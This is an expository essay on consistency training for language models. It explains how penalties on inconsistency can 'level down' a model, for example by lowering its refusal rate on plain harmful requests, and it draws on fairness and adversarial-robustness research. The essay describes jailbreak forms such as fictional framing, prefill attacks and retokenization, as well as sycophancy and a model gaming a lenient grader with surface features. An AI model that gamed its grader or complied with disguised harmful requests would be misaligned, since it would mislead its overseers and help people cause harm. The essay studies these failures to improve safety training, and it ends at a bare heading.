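# When Training an AI Model for Consistent Behavior Makes It Less Safe

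## What is consistency training, and what would leveling down look like?

Consistency training trains an AI model to behave the same way when inputs differ only in ways that should not matter. Computer vision researchers trained networks to respond alike to a photograph and a rotated copy of it, and several groups have since applied the idea to language models, mostly in the hope of making them safer. But a model can become more consistent either because its worse behavior improves to match the better (leveling up) or because its better behavior deteriorates to match the worse (leveling down). A measure of consistency alone cannot distinguish the two.

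The name comes from ethics. The view that inequality is bad in itself implies that it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even if this did nothing for the blind. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

Most of the safety work concerns two failures. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is added text that gets a harmful request past a model's training to refuse. For example, a model declines to help build a bomb but complies when someone asks for realistic fiction about building one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as the same kind of problem. In both, the model does the right thing when asked directly, but irrelevant text changes its answer. A user's preference for an answer doesn't change what 2 + 2 is, and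 a fictional frame doesn't make bomb instructions less dangerous. The paper calls the plain version of a request the clean prompt and the version with the added text the wrapped prompt. Training pushes the model to treat the wrapped prompt as if it were the clean one.

### The objective, term by term

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective like this:

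L(θ) = E [ d( f(x, τ₁; θ), f(x, τ₂; θ) ) ]

Here x is the underlying input, such as a particular harmful request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, each giving one "view" of x. For a jailbreak, one view is the bare request and the other is the request inside its disguise. θ is the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. The function f picks out what the training compares, which can be the model's output (the probabilities it assigns to possible answers) or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The distance d is zero when the two results are identical and grows as they differ. E is an expectation, here an average over many requests and many pairs of views. The whole expression, L, is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. Each training step computes how L would change if each parameter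 moved slightly (the gradient), then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, changing the presentations to target different failures and changing f to act on different parts of the network.

The formula has no term for the correct answer or for harm. This is much of the method's appeal, since nobody has to write a good response to every prompt. It is also the method's weak point because, as Africa and Mani put it, "consistency is not the same as correctness".

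People also have to judge whether the difference between the two views is irrelevant, and their judgment can be too crude. A user who suggests an answer, for example, is sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of consistency training to two small language models. They tested the models on questions the models got wrong without a hint, adding to each question a hint that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the correct hints lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because a model can minimize the loss by ignoring every hint.

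### Who moves toward whom

The formula treats the two views alike, but in practice researchers often give them different roles. One view goes to the teacher, which is the model, or the copy of a model, that supplies the target. The other goes to the student, which is the copy that training changes to match the target. The teacher's behavior on its view is called the reference.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical copies of a model, a student and a teacher, and freezes the teacher. The student is given the wrapped prompt and writes an answer. The teacher is given the clean prompt and computes how probable each piece of that answer would have been. Training then shifts the student toward answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. Because the teacher never changes,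 the target for any given prompt stays the same however badly the student goes wrong.

After each training step, a moving-average teacher's parameters become a blend of their old values and the student's new ones, for example 99% old and 1% new. The teacher can therefore improve as the student improves, but it can also pick up the student's mistakes, though more slowly.

Sometimes the same model processes both the clean and the wrapped prompt, with a stop-gradient in place of freezing. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a computed value as a constant. Here it is applied to the model's result on the clean prompt, so training can shrink the distance between the two results only through the wrapped prompt. Because both prompts use the same parameters, this training may still change how the model handles the clean prompt. Without a stop-gradient, a penalty on the distance can change the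 model through either prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that such a penalty can shrink the distance by making the model worse on the prompts where it was reliable.

### Why train on consistency at all

The fullest argument for consistency training is *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026). In their opening example, a model agrees with one user who suggests that MSG, the flavor enhancer, is safe, and with another who suggests that it is harmful. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so each can look coherent and earn a high score. Because the contradiction appears only when the replies are compared, Pres, Li and colleagues argue that training should score replies in groups.

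They replace the distance with a consistency function, φ, which takes several inputs and the model's outputs and returns a higher value the better the outputs fit together. This is more general than requiring the outputs to be the same, because φ can also return a higher value when a model that has learned that one statement is true rejects a statement that contradicts it.

There are other reasons to train for consistency. Checking whether two answers conflict is usually easier than writing the right answer, and another language model can do much of the checking. The training only has to constrain behavior that the model can already produce. Sycophancy and factual inconsistency have also persisted, and the older remedy, training on more data, may be running out because developers are close to the limits of public text.

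The point about groups of replies seems right to me as far as detection goes, and the MSG example makes it vividly.

Training for consistency alone doesn't determine which answer a model settles on, because a model that told both users MSG is harmful would be just as consistent as one that told both it is safe. Pres and colleagues concede a version of this problem. They write that "degenerate fixed points" may satisfy φ while producing useless answers, and give the example of a model so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. They propose training for consistency alongside the usual objectives that reward helpfulness, or adding consistency training late with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. They also say that they do not want perfectly consistent models.

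### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any model. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when it is stated plainly and 40% of the time when it is disguised, a gap of 55 percentage points. If 99% of the harmful requests it receives are plain and the rest are disguised, it complies with 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 5.55% of them. Now suppose training reduces the gap to zero.

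| Refusal rate, plain / disguised | Gap | Rise on the worse side | Fall on the better side | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 40 (before training) | 55 | – | – | 5.55% |
| 95 / 95 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 5% |
| 67.5 / 67.5 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 32.5% |
| 40 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 60% |

All three outcomes reduce the gap to zero. The first is leveling up, the last is leveling down, and the midpoint is half of each.

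The two middle columns come from a simple identity. Write b for the refusal rate on the better side and w for the rate on the worse side, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The gap shrinks by (b₀ − w₀) − (b₁ − w₁), which regroups as

(w₁ − w₀) + (b₀ − b₁),

the rise on the worse side plus the fall on the better side. Either part can be negative. A model that ends at 98/98 has closed the gap with a rise of 58 and a "fall" of −3, since the better side improved as well. Knowing that the gap shrank by 55 points tells you only the sum, so anyone who wants to know what training did needs both rates, before and after.

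The effect on overall compliance depends on the mix of requests. If 99% of them are plain, even the ideal outcome lowers overall compliance by only 0.55 points, while the midpoint raises it by about 27. In this example, the midpoint does net harm whenever more than half of the requests are plain. But someone who has found a disguise that works will presumably use it every time, and the midpoint cuts compliance with that person's requests from 60% to 32.5%. Whether the midpoint is better than the starting point therefore depends on whether one worries more about casual askers or determined attackers. Ending at 40/40 would be worse than the midpoint against both groups.

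Published measures of consistency are often the difference between two rates. Han and colleagues report a "biased reasoning rate", which is how often the model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it, minus how often it picks that answer without the suggestion. Gautam and colleagues measure the effect of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, as the compliance rate under attack minus the rate without it. A model that complied with every harmful request, with or without the attack, would get a perfect score of zero.

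Han and colleagues also report an invariance rate, the share of cases in which the answers to the two prompts coincide. This is stricter than a difference between averages, but it too can improve while the model gets much worse. Suppose every request in the example has the same odds of refusal and we count only whether the model refused. Two independently sampled answers then agree 41% of the time before training. If training brings both refusal rates to 95%, they agree 90.5% of the time. If it brings both to 40%, they agree 52% of the time, which is still higher than before training. Han and colleagues also report that the rate at which models adopted the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, and they tested general abilities separately.

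Such separate tests do find drawbacks. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the same sentence can be cut into tokens in many ways, some of which attackers use to get around refusals. Wolf and Kudriashov (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained models from three families to respond similarly however the prompt was cut. The models became more robust to these attacks but lost some accuracy on standard benchmarks, a loss that measuring only the gap in behavior would have missed.

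### Three outcomes that look alike

Leveling down, in the strict sense, means that the gap closes because behavior that was good before training gets worse. In the example, the plain refusal rate drops below 95%.

Copying a bad reference is a different problem. Suppose a frozen teacher refuses about 95% of plain harmful requests and complies with the rest. If training uses those compliant answers as targets, the student learns to comply with the disguised versions too, including any it used to refuse. A stop-gradient doesn't help, because it only keeps the reference from moving, and this reference was bad from the start. Selecting the training examples does help. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe, and for their jailbreak training they kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised. Africa and Mani make the more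 general point that training for agreement may reinforce a bad behavior that is stable across all the views used in training.

The model can also close the gap by refusing every request or by answering every request. If it refuses everything, it ends at 100/100, with a gap of zero and no harmful compliance, which would be the best result in the table. Only a test with harmless requests would show that the model had become useless.

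Gupta and colleagues found a partial case of this. One of their trained models answered D on 54% of multiple-choice questions that contained no hint. A model that favors D will seldom follow a hint that names A, B or C, so it looks resistant to hints in general. They recounted, treating any wrong answer as a failure and leaving out the questions where D was correct. By this count, training had removed only 18% of the errors when the hint came just after the answer options, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. Accuracy on questions without hints had fallen by at most five points, so checking that accuracy alone would have given little warning.

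## Why can a penalty on inconsistency reward making good behavior worse?

Whether training levels a model up or down depends on whether each training step improves or worsens the better side. Calculus shows when a step worsens it. The calculation is simplest for a penalty that machine learning researchers invented to stop classifiers from relying on misleading clues.

### Penalties on unequal risk

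*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by using the landscape, then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose the training photographs come from two countries, with pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass varies between these two "environments", while the link between cows and their shape does not. A method that keeps only the stable links should therefore rely on shape.

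A model's risk in an environment is its average loss there. In invariant risk minimization, the model turns an input into features, and a final classifier turns those features into an answer. The features are invariant if the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Because this condition is hard to enforce directly, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the model's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and add a penalty that grows with how much a slight change in w would change the risk in any environment. They note in passing that a predictor that uses no features is also invariant, though it predicts badly.

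Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed a blunter penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method, V-REx, minimizes the sum of the risks plus β times their variance. When β is zero, this is ordinary training. As β grows, making the risks equal comes to matter more than making them low.

V-REx's developers knew that its penalty could make a model worse in the environment where it did best, and they intended this. In one of their experiments, a classifier labels red and green handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). A green digit is high 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Shape predicts the label less well than color during training (75% against 85%), but it remains predictive in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on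 the test, while V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%. The loss of about 16 points in training accuracy was worthwhile because those points came from relying on color, which is misleading in the test.

Safety training usually starts from the opposite situation. A model that refuses a plainly stated harmful request is doing what its developers want and isn't relying on a shortcut that will fail later, so making it refuse such requests less often has no benefit.

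Even for image classifiers, the benefit is doubtful. When Krueger and colleagues chose their settings without looking at the test environment, V-REx, invariant risk minimization and ordinary training scored within about a point and a half of each other on four benchmarks, including a version of the colored digits. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) later tested on real photographs and also found no clear advantage over ordinary training.

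### The gradient for two contexts

Now take a reliable context, a, and a harder one, o. For Wang and colleagues, a is a prompt whose answer a simple rule can check, such as a multiple-choice question, and o is an open-ended prompt about the same matter, which usually needs a language model as the grader. Call the two risks Ra and Ro. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the V-REx objective (with the average risk in place of the sum) becomes

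L = ½(Ra + Ro) + (λ/4)(Ra − Ro)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Write ∇Ra for the gradient of Ra, which points in the direction that raises Ra fastest. Differentiating L gives

∇L = ½(∇Ra + ∇Ro) + (λ/2)(Ra − Ro)(∇Ra − ∇Ro).

Suppose the model does better in context a, so that Ra is smaller than Ro. Let m = λ|Ra − Ro|, the penalty's strength times the size of the gap. Collecting the terms gives

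∇L = ½(1 − m)∇Ra + ½(1 + m)∇Ro.

Training moves the parameters against ∇L. When m is below 1, both coefficients are positive, so the objective pushes both risks down. At m = 1, the coefficient on Ra is zero, and the objective no longer pushes Ra down. When m is above 1, that coefficient is negative, so its term pushes Ra up. The model then gets worse where it was good, unless the other term offsets the increase.

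Qiao and Low derive the same result for any number of environments: the push on an environment reverses once its risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the average. They report that the better-performing models usually need λ above 100. With two contexts and λ = 100, a gap of just over 0.01 between their risks is enough to reverse the push. Qiao and Low see this reversal as a possible benefit. If a model has memorized mislabeled examples from one environment, its risk there looks unusually low, and the reversed push makes the model "unlearn" them. That makes sense for memorized noise, but a safety-trained refusal can also have an unusually low risk, and the push on it would reverse in the same way.

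### A numerical example

Let Ra = 0.1, Ro = 0.6 and λ = 4. The gap is 0.5, so m = 2. Suppose first that Ro can't improve and stays at 0.6. Then L is lowest where ½ + (λ/2)(Ra − Ro) = 0, which gives Ra = Ro − 1/λ = 0.35.

| | Ra | Ro | Average risk | Penalty | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Good context worsens by 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.0625 | 0.5375 |
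| Hard context improves by 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.0625 | 0.2875 |

In the second row, the model is worse in one context and no better in any other, yet L falls from 0.60 to 0.5375 because the penalty shrinks by more than the average risk grows. A stronger penalty would favor even worse behavior. At λ = 100, L is lowest when Ra = 0.59, which is almost as high as the risk in the hard context.

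In the third row, the gap shrinks by the same amount because behavior in the hard context improves, and L falls much further. So the objective favors improving the worse behavior where that is possible. The problem arises when behavior in the hard context improves slowly or not at all.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

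- The model does better in the reliable context (Ra < Ro).
- ∇Ra is not zero, so a small change to the parameters can still affect the reliable context.
- Either ∇Ro is zero, or the two gradients do not lie along the same line.

Then, whenever λ > 1/|Ra − Ro|, a small step in some direction lowers L and raises Ra. This condition is equivalent to m > 1. In the example, it requires λ above 2.

The proof uses a direction d, which is ∇Ra minus its component along ∇Ro, or ∇Ra itself if ∇Ro is zero. Because d is perpendicular to ∇Ro, a small step along d leaves Ro unchanged, to a first approximation. The step raises Ra at a rate of |d|² and changes L at a rate of ½(1 − m)|d|², which is negative when m exceeds 1.

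Even with no penalty, a direction that lowers L and raises Ra exists if the two gradients lie along different lines, because a step that raises Ra slightly and lowers Ro a lot reduces the plain average. Beyond the threshold, however, damaging the good context lowers L even if the hard context does not improve. This is the leveling down shown in the second row of the table.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will move in direction d. From any point, infinitely many directions lower L, and gradient descent takes the one directly opposite ∇L, which is generally not d. Wang and colleagues compared the symmetric penalty with a version that holds the good side's risk fixed, but they don't report the λ they used for it, so their paper doesn't show whether the symmetric runs passed the threshold.

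### When an ordinary step does the damage

For a small step of size η against ∇L, the change in Ra is approximately

−(η/2) [ (1 − m)|∇Ra|² + (1 + m) ∇Ra·∇Ro ].

The dot product ∇Ra·∇Ro equals the two gradients' lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the gradients have equal length, the bracket has the same sign as (1 − m) + (1 + m) × cosine, and Ra rises when that is negative:

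cosine < (m − 1)/(m + 1).

In the example, m = 2, so the good context gets worse only if the cosine is below 1/3, which means an angle of more than about 70 degrees. An ordinary step improves the hard context whatever the angle, even when it makes the good context worse.

Researchers who train one model on several tasks use a similar test. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. The formula gives the same boundary at m = 1. At m = 2, two gradients with a cosine of 0.2 do not conflict by this definition, but the step would still make the good context worse because the variance penalty makes mildly compatible tasks compete.

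The damage can be temporary. If the two gradients in the example stay at right angles and keep the same constant length, Ra climbs from 0.10 to about 0.14 while Ro falls to about 0.39. By then the gap has shrunk to 0.25 and m has dropped to 1, and both risks fall from there. Ra is back at 0.10 by the time Ro reaches 0.20. The same training run would therefore show leveling down if it stopped early, but improvement in both contexts if it continued long enough.

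### Contexts that share a skill

Solving the condition for m shows that the good side worsens only if m > (1 + cosine)/(1 − cosine). That means m has to exceed 3 when the cosine is 0.5 and 19 when it is 0.9. In the example, getting m above 19 would take a λ above 38. If the gradients have equal length and point in exactly the same direction, no penalty of this kind, however strong, makes an ordinary step harmful.

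This matters because the two contexts may draw on the same skill. If a model refuses both plain and disguised requests by recognizing harmful intent, improving this recognition lowers both risks. The gradients should then point in similar directions, and the model cannot easily get worse at one without getting worse at the other. Leveling down is mostly a danger when the model refuses plain requests because they contain certain words, but would have to recognize harmful intent behind a fictional frame to refuse the disguised ones. In that case, the gradients may have little in common. The cosine can also change during training. Once the model has learned most of what the shared skill offers, what remains is presumably specific to each context, and the protection against leveling down weakens.

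The lengths of the gradients also matter. In general, the limit on the cosine is (m − 1)/(m + 1) multiplied by |∇Ra|/|∇Ro|. A model that is nearly perfect in the good context often has a short gradient there, which lowers the limit and helps protect that context. A hard context that barely responds to training also has a short gradient, but this raises the limit. If ∇Ro is a third as long as ∇Ra and m is 2, the limit reaches 1, and the good context gets worse unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

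This analysis covers a single small step, and the effect of many steps may not be the simple sum of their separate effects. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are harmless by themselves, but expect trouble when the gradients also have very unequal lengths and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. In the experiments in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), the share of conflicting gradients during training was a poor predictor of the model's performance. Those experiments used a plain average of the losses, without a variance penalty, so they don't test the condition derived here, but they do suggest that a measured cosine is weak evidence about the outcome of training.

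### Penalties on outputs

V-REx needs a score for every answer. Much of the consistency training for language models, such as that of Han and colleagues, instead compares the answers directly, which makes it easier for the penalty to reward making good behavior worse.

Let p be the probability of refusing a plainly stated harmful request and q the probability of refusing it in disguise, and suppose training can move each freely. When p is higher than q, training on the penalty (p − q)² lowers p and raises q at the same rate, so they meet at the midpoint. A model that starts at 95% and 40% ends at 67.5% on both, the midpoint outcome in the earlier table of refusal rates. This penalty has no threshold to cross, because no other term pushes toward refusal. It behaves like the risk penalty as m goes to infinity and (m − 1)/(m + 1) approaches 1. If p and q depend on shared parameters, a shared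 skill slows the fall in p. But if their gradients have equal length, p still falls at every step unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction.

The midpoint result assumes that probabilities move freely. A language model computes a score and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, and near either end of that range even a sizable change in the score hardly changes the probability. If training adjusts two independent scores under the same penalty, the model that starts at 95% and 40% ends at about 88% on both, so the higher probability falls by 7 points instead of 27.5. This is still leveling down, but it suggests that strongly trained refusals have some protection that the simple calculation leaves out.

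Penalties on risk and penalties on outputs also measure different kinds of inconsistency. A model that fails on 20% of plain requests and on a different 20% of disguised ones has equal risks, so V-REx does not penalize it, but a penalty on outputs does. Conversely, a model can behave identically in both contexts and still show unequal risks if one of the two graders makes more mistakes.

### An unreliable grader on the harder side

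Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability q (a new use of the letter), at random. If the model's true error rate is e, its measured error rate is

q + (1 − 2q)e.

Qiao and Low use this formula for mislabeled training data. With q = 0.3, even a perfect model has a measured error rate of 0.3. A model with a true error rate of 0.1 in both contexts scores 0.10 under an exact rule and 0.34 under this grader. A penalty on outputs could be zero here because the model may already behave the same way in both contexts, but a penalty on risk is positive because the measured error rates differ. With λ above about 4.2, the risk penalty pushes the model to do worse in the context with the accurate grader.

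The noise also weakens the push to improve. The measured improvement in the hard context is only 1 − 2q of the real one, here 40%, so ∇Ro shrinks by the same factor. With this grader, the measured risk of 0.6 in the numerical example could come from a true error rate of 75%. If the gradients of the two true error rates have equal length, the limit on the cosine rises from 1/3 to 5/6. The penalty could then make good behavior worse even when the contexts share a good deal of skill.

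V-REx cannot distinguish a context that the model has not yet learned from one that is inherently noisy, and Krueger and colleagues, who developed the method, warn that it can force "equally bad predictions everywhere". They analyze a small system in which one variable causes a second, which causes a third, and the model has to predict the second from the other two. If the randomness in the third variable differs between environments, requiring equal risks leads the model to rely on the cause, as they intended. If the randomness in the second variable differs instead, the same requirement makes the model ignore the cause and rely entirely on the effect.

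One possible remedy is to compare regrets, meaning how far each risk lies above the lowest achievable in that context. In the example with equal true error rates, subtracting the grader's floor of 0.3 reduces the apparent gap from 0.24 to 0.06. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting an estimate of the noise in each environment, but it did not help. Simulations in *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) were more encouraging, though they addressed the simpler problem of summarizing data from five sources in a few dimensions. When the sources had different amounts of noise, minimizing the worst regret could lead to a lower worst-case error than minimizing measured error directly. The remedy is hard to apply to a language model that grades open-ended answers because the floor is usually unknown.

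Random or overly strict grading makes leveling down more likely, but a grader that is easy to fool makes it less likely and hides bad behavior on the harder, open-ended prompts. Wang and colleagues describe rewards on these prompts as both noisy and "gameable", and they model gameability as a bonus for surface features that the grader rewards. A model that learns to produce those features lowers its measured Ro without behaving any better. This narrows the gap between Ro and Ra, which weakens the pressure to worsen behavior in the good context. If Ro falls below Ra, the penalty even starts to push Ra down.

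## Did leveling down appear in classifiers before language models?

Yes, it appeared in at least two fields. Researchers who tried to make classifiers work equally well for different groups of people often made the better-served group worse off, and sometimes every group. When others tried to make image classifiers resist tampering, accuracy on ordinary images fell as resistance rose. Later work recovered a good part of that accuracy, although the loss had at first looked unavoidable.

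### Equal error rates across groups

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses a system that predicts lung cancer to show how a fairness requirement called "equal opportunity" can go wrong. The requirement is that the system's recall, or true positive rate, be the same for every group. Recall here is the share of future cancer cases the system catches, and it is lower for Black patients than for white patients. The developers first take the Black patients about whom the system is least sure and move some of them from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but the system then misses more cancers among white patients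 and catches no more among Black patients.

Few developers would knowingly make a classifier worse for one group to equalize results, but standard methods have this effect. Equal opportunity requires equal recall across groups but doesn't specify the level, so developers usually choose the most accurate classifier among those that are equal enough. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, because the original was nearly as likely to be wrong as the new one. The way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change low-confidence predictions in both groups, raising recall in one and lowering it in the other. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group's recall would mean changing predictions that are probably right. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the two-sided strategy is optimal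 when the classifier's confidence scores are accurate.

They also ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census data, after enlarging the model so that it could treat men and women differently. They equalized three different rates in turn. Each time, the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's fell. The rate fell for men on two of the measures and for women on the third. Fairness reports tend to give only the gap between groups, so a developer who followed that practice would have missed these drops.

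### When every group gets worse

Mittelstadt's coauthor Chris Russell had already worked on a more extreme case in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". They compared photographs labeled male with the rest and averaged the results over 13 attributes. One method they tested penalizes the squared difference between the two groups' average scores on photographs that show the attribute. This penalty has the same form as the penalty (p − q)² on refusal probabilities, except that it compares averages over different people.

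The table applies the earlier identity to their results for four methods, each against its own baseline. The changes are in percentage points.

| Method | Gap in recall | Change in recall, worse-served group | Change in recall, better-served group | Change in worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | 12.5 → 3.8 | −9.0 | −17.8 | −2.3 |
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 | −28.7 | −33.0 | −5.1 |
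| Reweighting the examples | 15.2 → 7.7 | +2.7 | −4.9 | −0.5 |
| Separate classifiers for each group | 15.2 → 9.6 | +9.0 | +3.3 | −0.6 |

With the fairness penalty, recall fell from 73.9% to 56.1% in the better-served group and from 61.3% to 52.3% in the other. The gap narrowed only because the better-served group lost more. FairMixup, which applies a related penalty to blends of images from the two groups, hurt performance more. Stopping training at a bad point doesn't explain these losses, since Zietlow and colleagues reported each model at the point in training when its worst group's accuracy was highest.

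The results in the last two rows are better. Reweighting produced a mixture of leveling up and leveling down, and separate classifiers raised recall in both groups. But the separate classifiers also had slightly lower accuracy in both groups, so some of their gain in recall must have come from labeling more cases positive, including some that were negative.

Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the size of modern networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so recall on those images is close to 100% for both groups and the penalty has almost nothing to equalize. The gap appears on new images because the network generalizes worse for one group than for the other. A penalty computed on the training images can't measure that gap, but it can still shrink the gap by making the network worse in general. They conjecture that it does this by adding noise to the gradients,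 but didn't test this separately.

Zietlow and colleagues' own method creates extra training photographs by blending similar faces in an image generator. It raised the worst group's accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.4%, but no other method they compared raised it at all. The recall gap grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points, and recall in the worse-served group fell by 1.6 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would have rejected this method in favor of the fairness penalty. The researchers recommend judging a classifier by its error on the worst-performing group and collecting more data for that group.

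### Minimum levels instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers require a minimum recall for every group, say 90%, instead of the same recall for every group. Lowering a group's recall never helps to meet a minimum, so the incentive to level down disappears.

They tried this on the census data by adjusting a separate decision threshold for each group. When they enforced equal selection rates (the share of each group that gets a positive decision), the men's rate fell as the women's rose. When they gradually raised a minimum selection rate instead, the women's rate rose until it met the men's, and then both rose together. For the same degree of equality, using a minimum rate usually lowers overall accuracy more, because it changes decisions that the classifier was more confident about. They measured these rates on the training data, which is enough to show how the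 constraint works. With a large network, developers would have to check the minimum on new data, for the reason Zietlow and colleagues give.

The same idea applies easily to refusals. In the earlier example, requiring a refusal rate of at least 95% on both sides would rule out the midpoint. Developers would also need a minimum rate for answering harmless requests, to rule out a model that refuses everything.

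Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves describe cases where leveling down may be justified. If a college spends heavily on its men's teams and can't afford to do the same for women, fair funding means cutting the men's budget. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licenses until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. For strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, making people more equal is reason enough to level down.

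These replies are good when the thing being equalized is scarce, or when withdrawing it pressures someone to extend it. Cancer detection is different, because missing a white patient's tumor doesn't free up a diagnosis for anyone else. Refusals aren't scarce either. No one is treated unfairly when a model refuses plainly stated requests for bomb instructions more reliably than disguised ones, so equality in safety training matters only for the better behavior it is supposed to bring.

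### TRADES and the cost of robustness

Work on adversarial robustness is a closer precedent for safety training than work on fairness, because it compares two versions of one input rather than groups of people whose photographs and medical records differ. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. The unaltered image corresponds to the clean prompt and the altered one to the wrapped prompt.

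Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a defense called TRADES, which *SORA* (2026) still uses as a baseline. Its objective is

L(θ) = E [ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f(x) the network's prediction and ℓ a measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The maximum is over all altered copies x′ within a small distance of x. For each image, training first searches for the copy whose prediction differs most from the original's, usually in about ten small steps. It then adjusts the network to improve the prediction on x and reduce the difference between its predictions on x and x′. The second term, a consistency penalty of strength β, has no stop-gradient, so it can change the prediction on either image.

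A toy example from the same paper divides a line into short strips labeled alternately 0 and 1, each so narrow that an attacker can always push a point into the next one. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly is wrong on every point after an attack. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As β grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier toward the second. The loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this example because no classifier can do well on both unaltered and attacked points.

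The trade-off is less stark on real images. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and "robust" accuracy is accuracy under attack. The gap between the two narrows from row to row, and the last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of that narrowing that came from falling clean accuracy.

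| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share due to leveling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 19% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 39% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 68% |

At first, a stronger penalty mostly levels up, narrowing the gap by raising robust accuracy. By the last row, robust accuracy has almost stopped improving, and the gap narrows mainly because clean accuracy falls. The gradient argument predicts this when the harder side responds slowly. On handwritten digits, an easier task, increasing β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

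### Was the loss avoidable?

Mittelstadt and colleagues reserve the term "levelling down" for losses that aren't necessary for anyone else's gain. By that standard, the fall in clean accuracy counts as levelling down only if another training method could have avoided it without giving up robustness.

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to small changes in the input. Each example has one feature that usually matches the label and many others that are each only weakly correlated with it. Together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse the prediction by shifting each of them slightly. A classifier that ignores the weak features is robust, but it is wrong whenever the strong feature doesn't match the label.

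Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are like this. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. They then proved that if classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any attack that moves an image by less than r. The classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. After such an attack, the image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label doesn't change.

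So the trade-off isn't built into these images. But the proof uses the distance to every possible image in a class, while a network learns only from its training images. Yang and colleagues found that robustly trained networks did much worse on new images than on training images, and blamed current methods for the trade-off. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) found that the classes overlapped in the networks' learned features for every training method it tested. Both findings can be true because a good classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

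### Making the penalty one-sided

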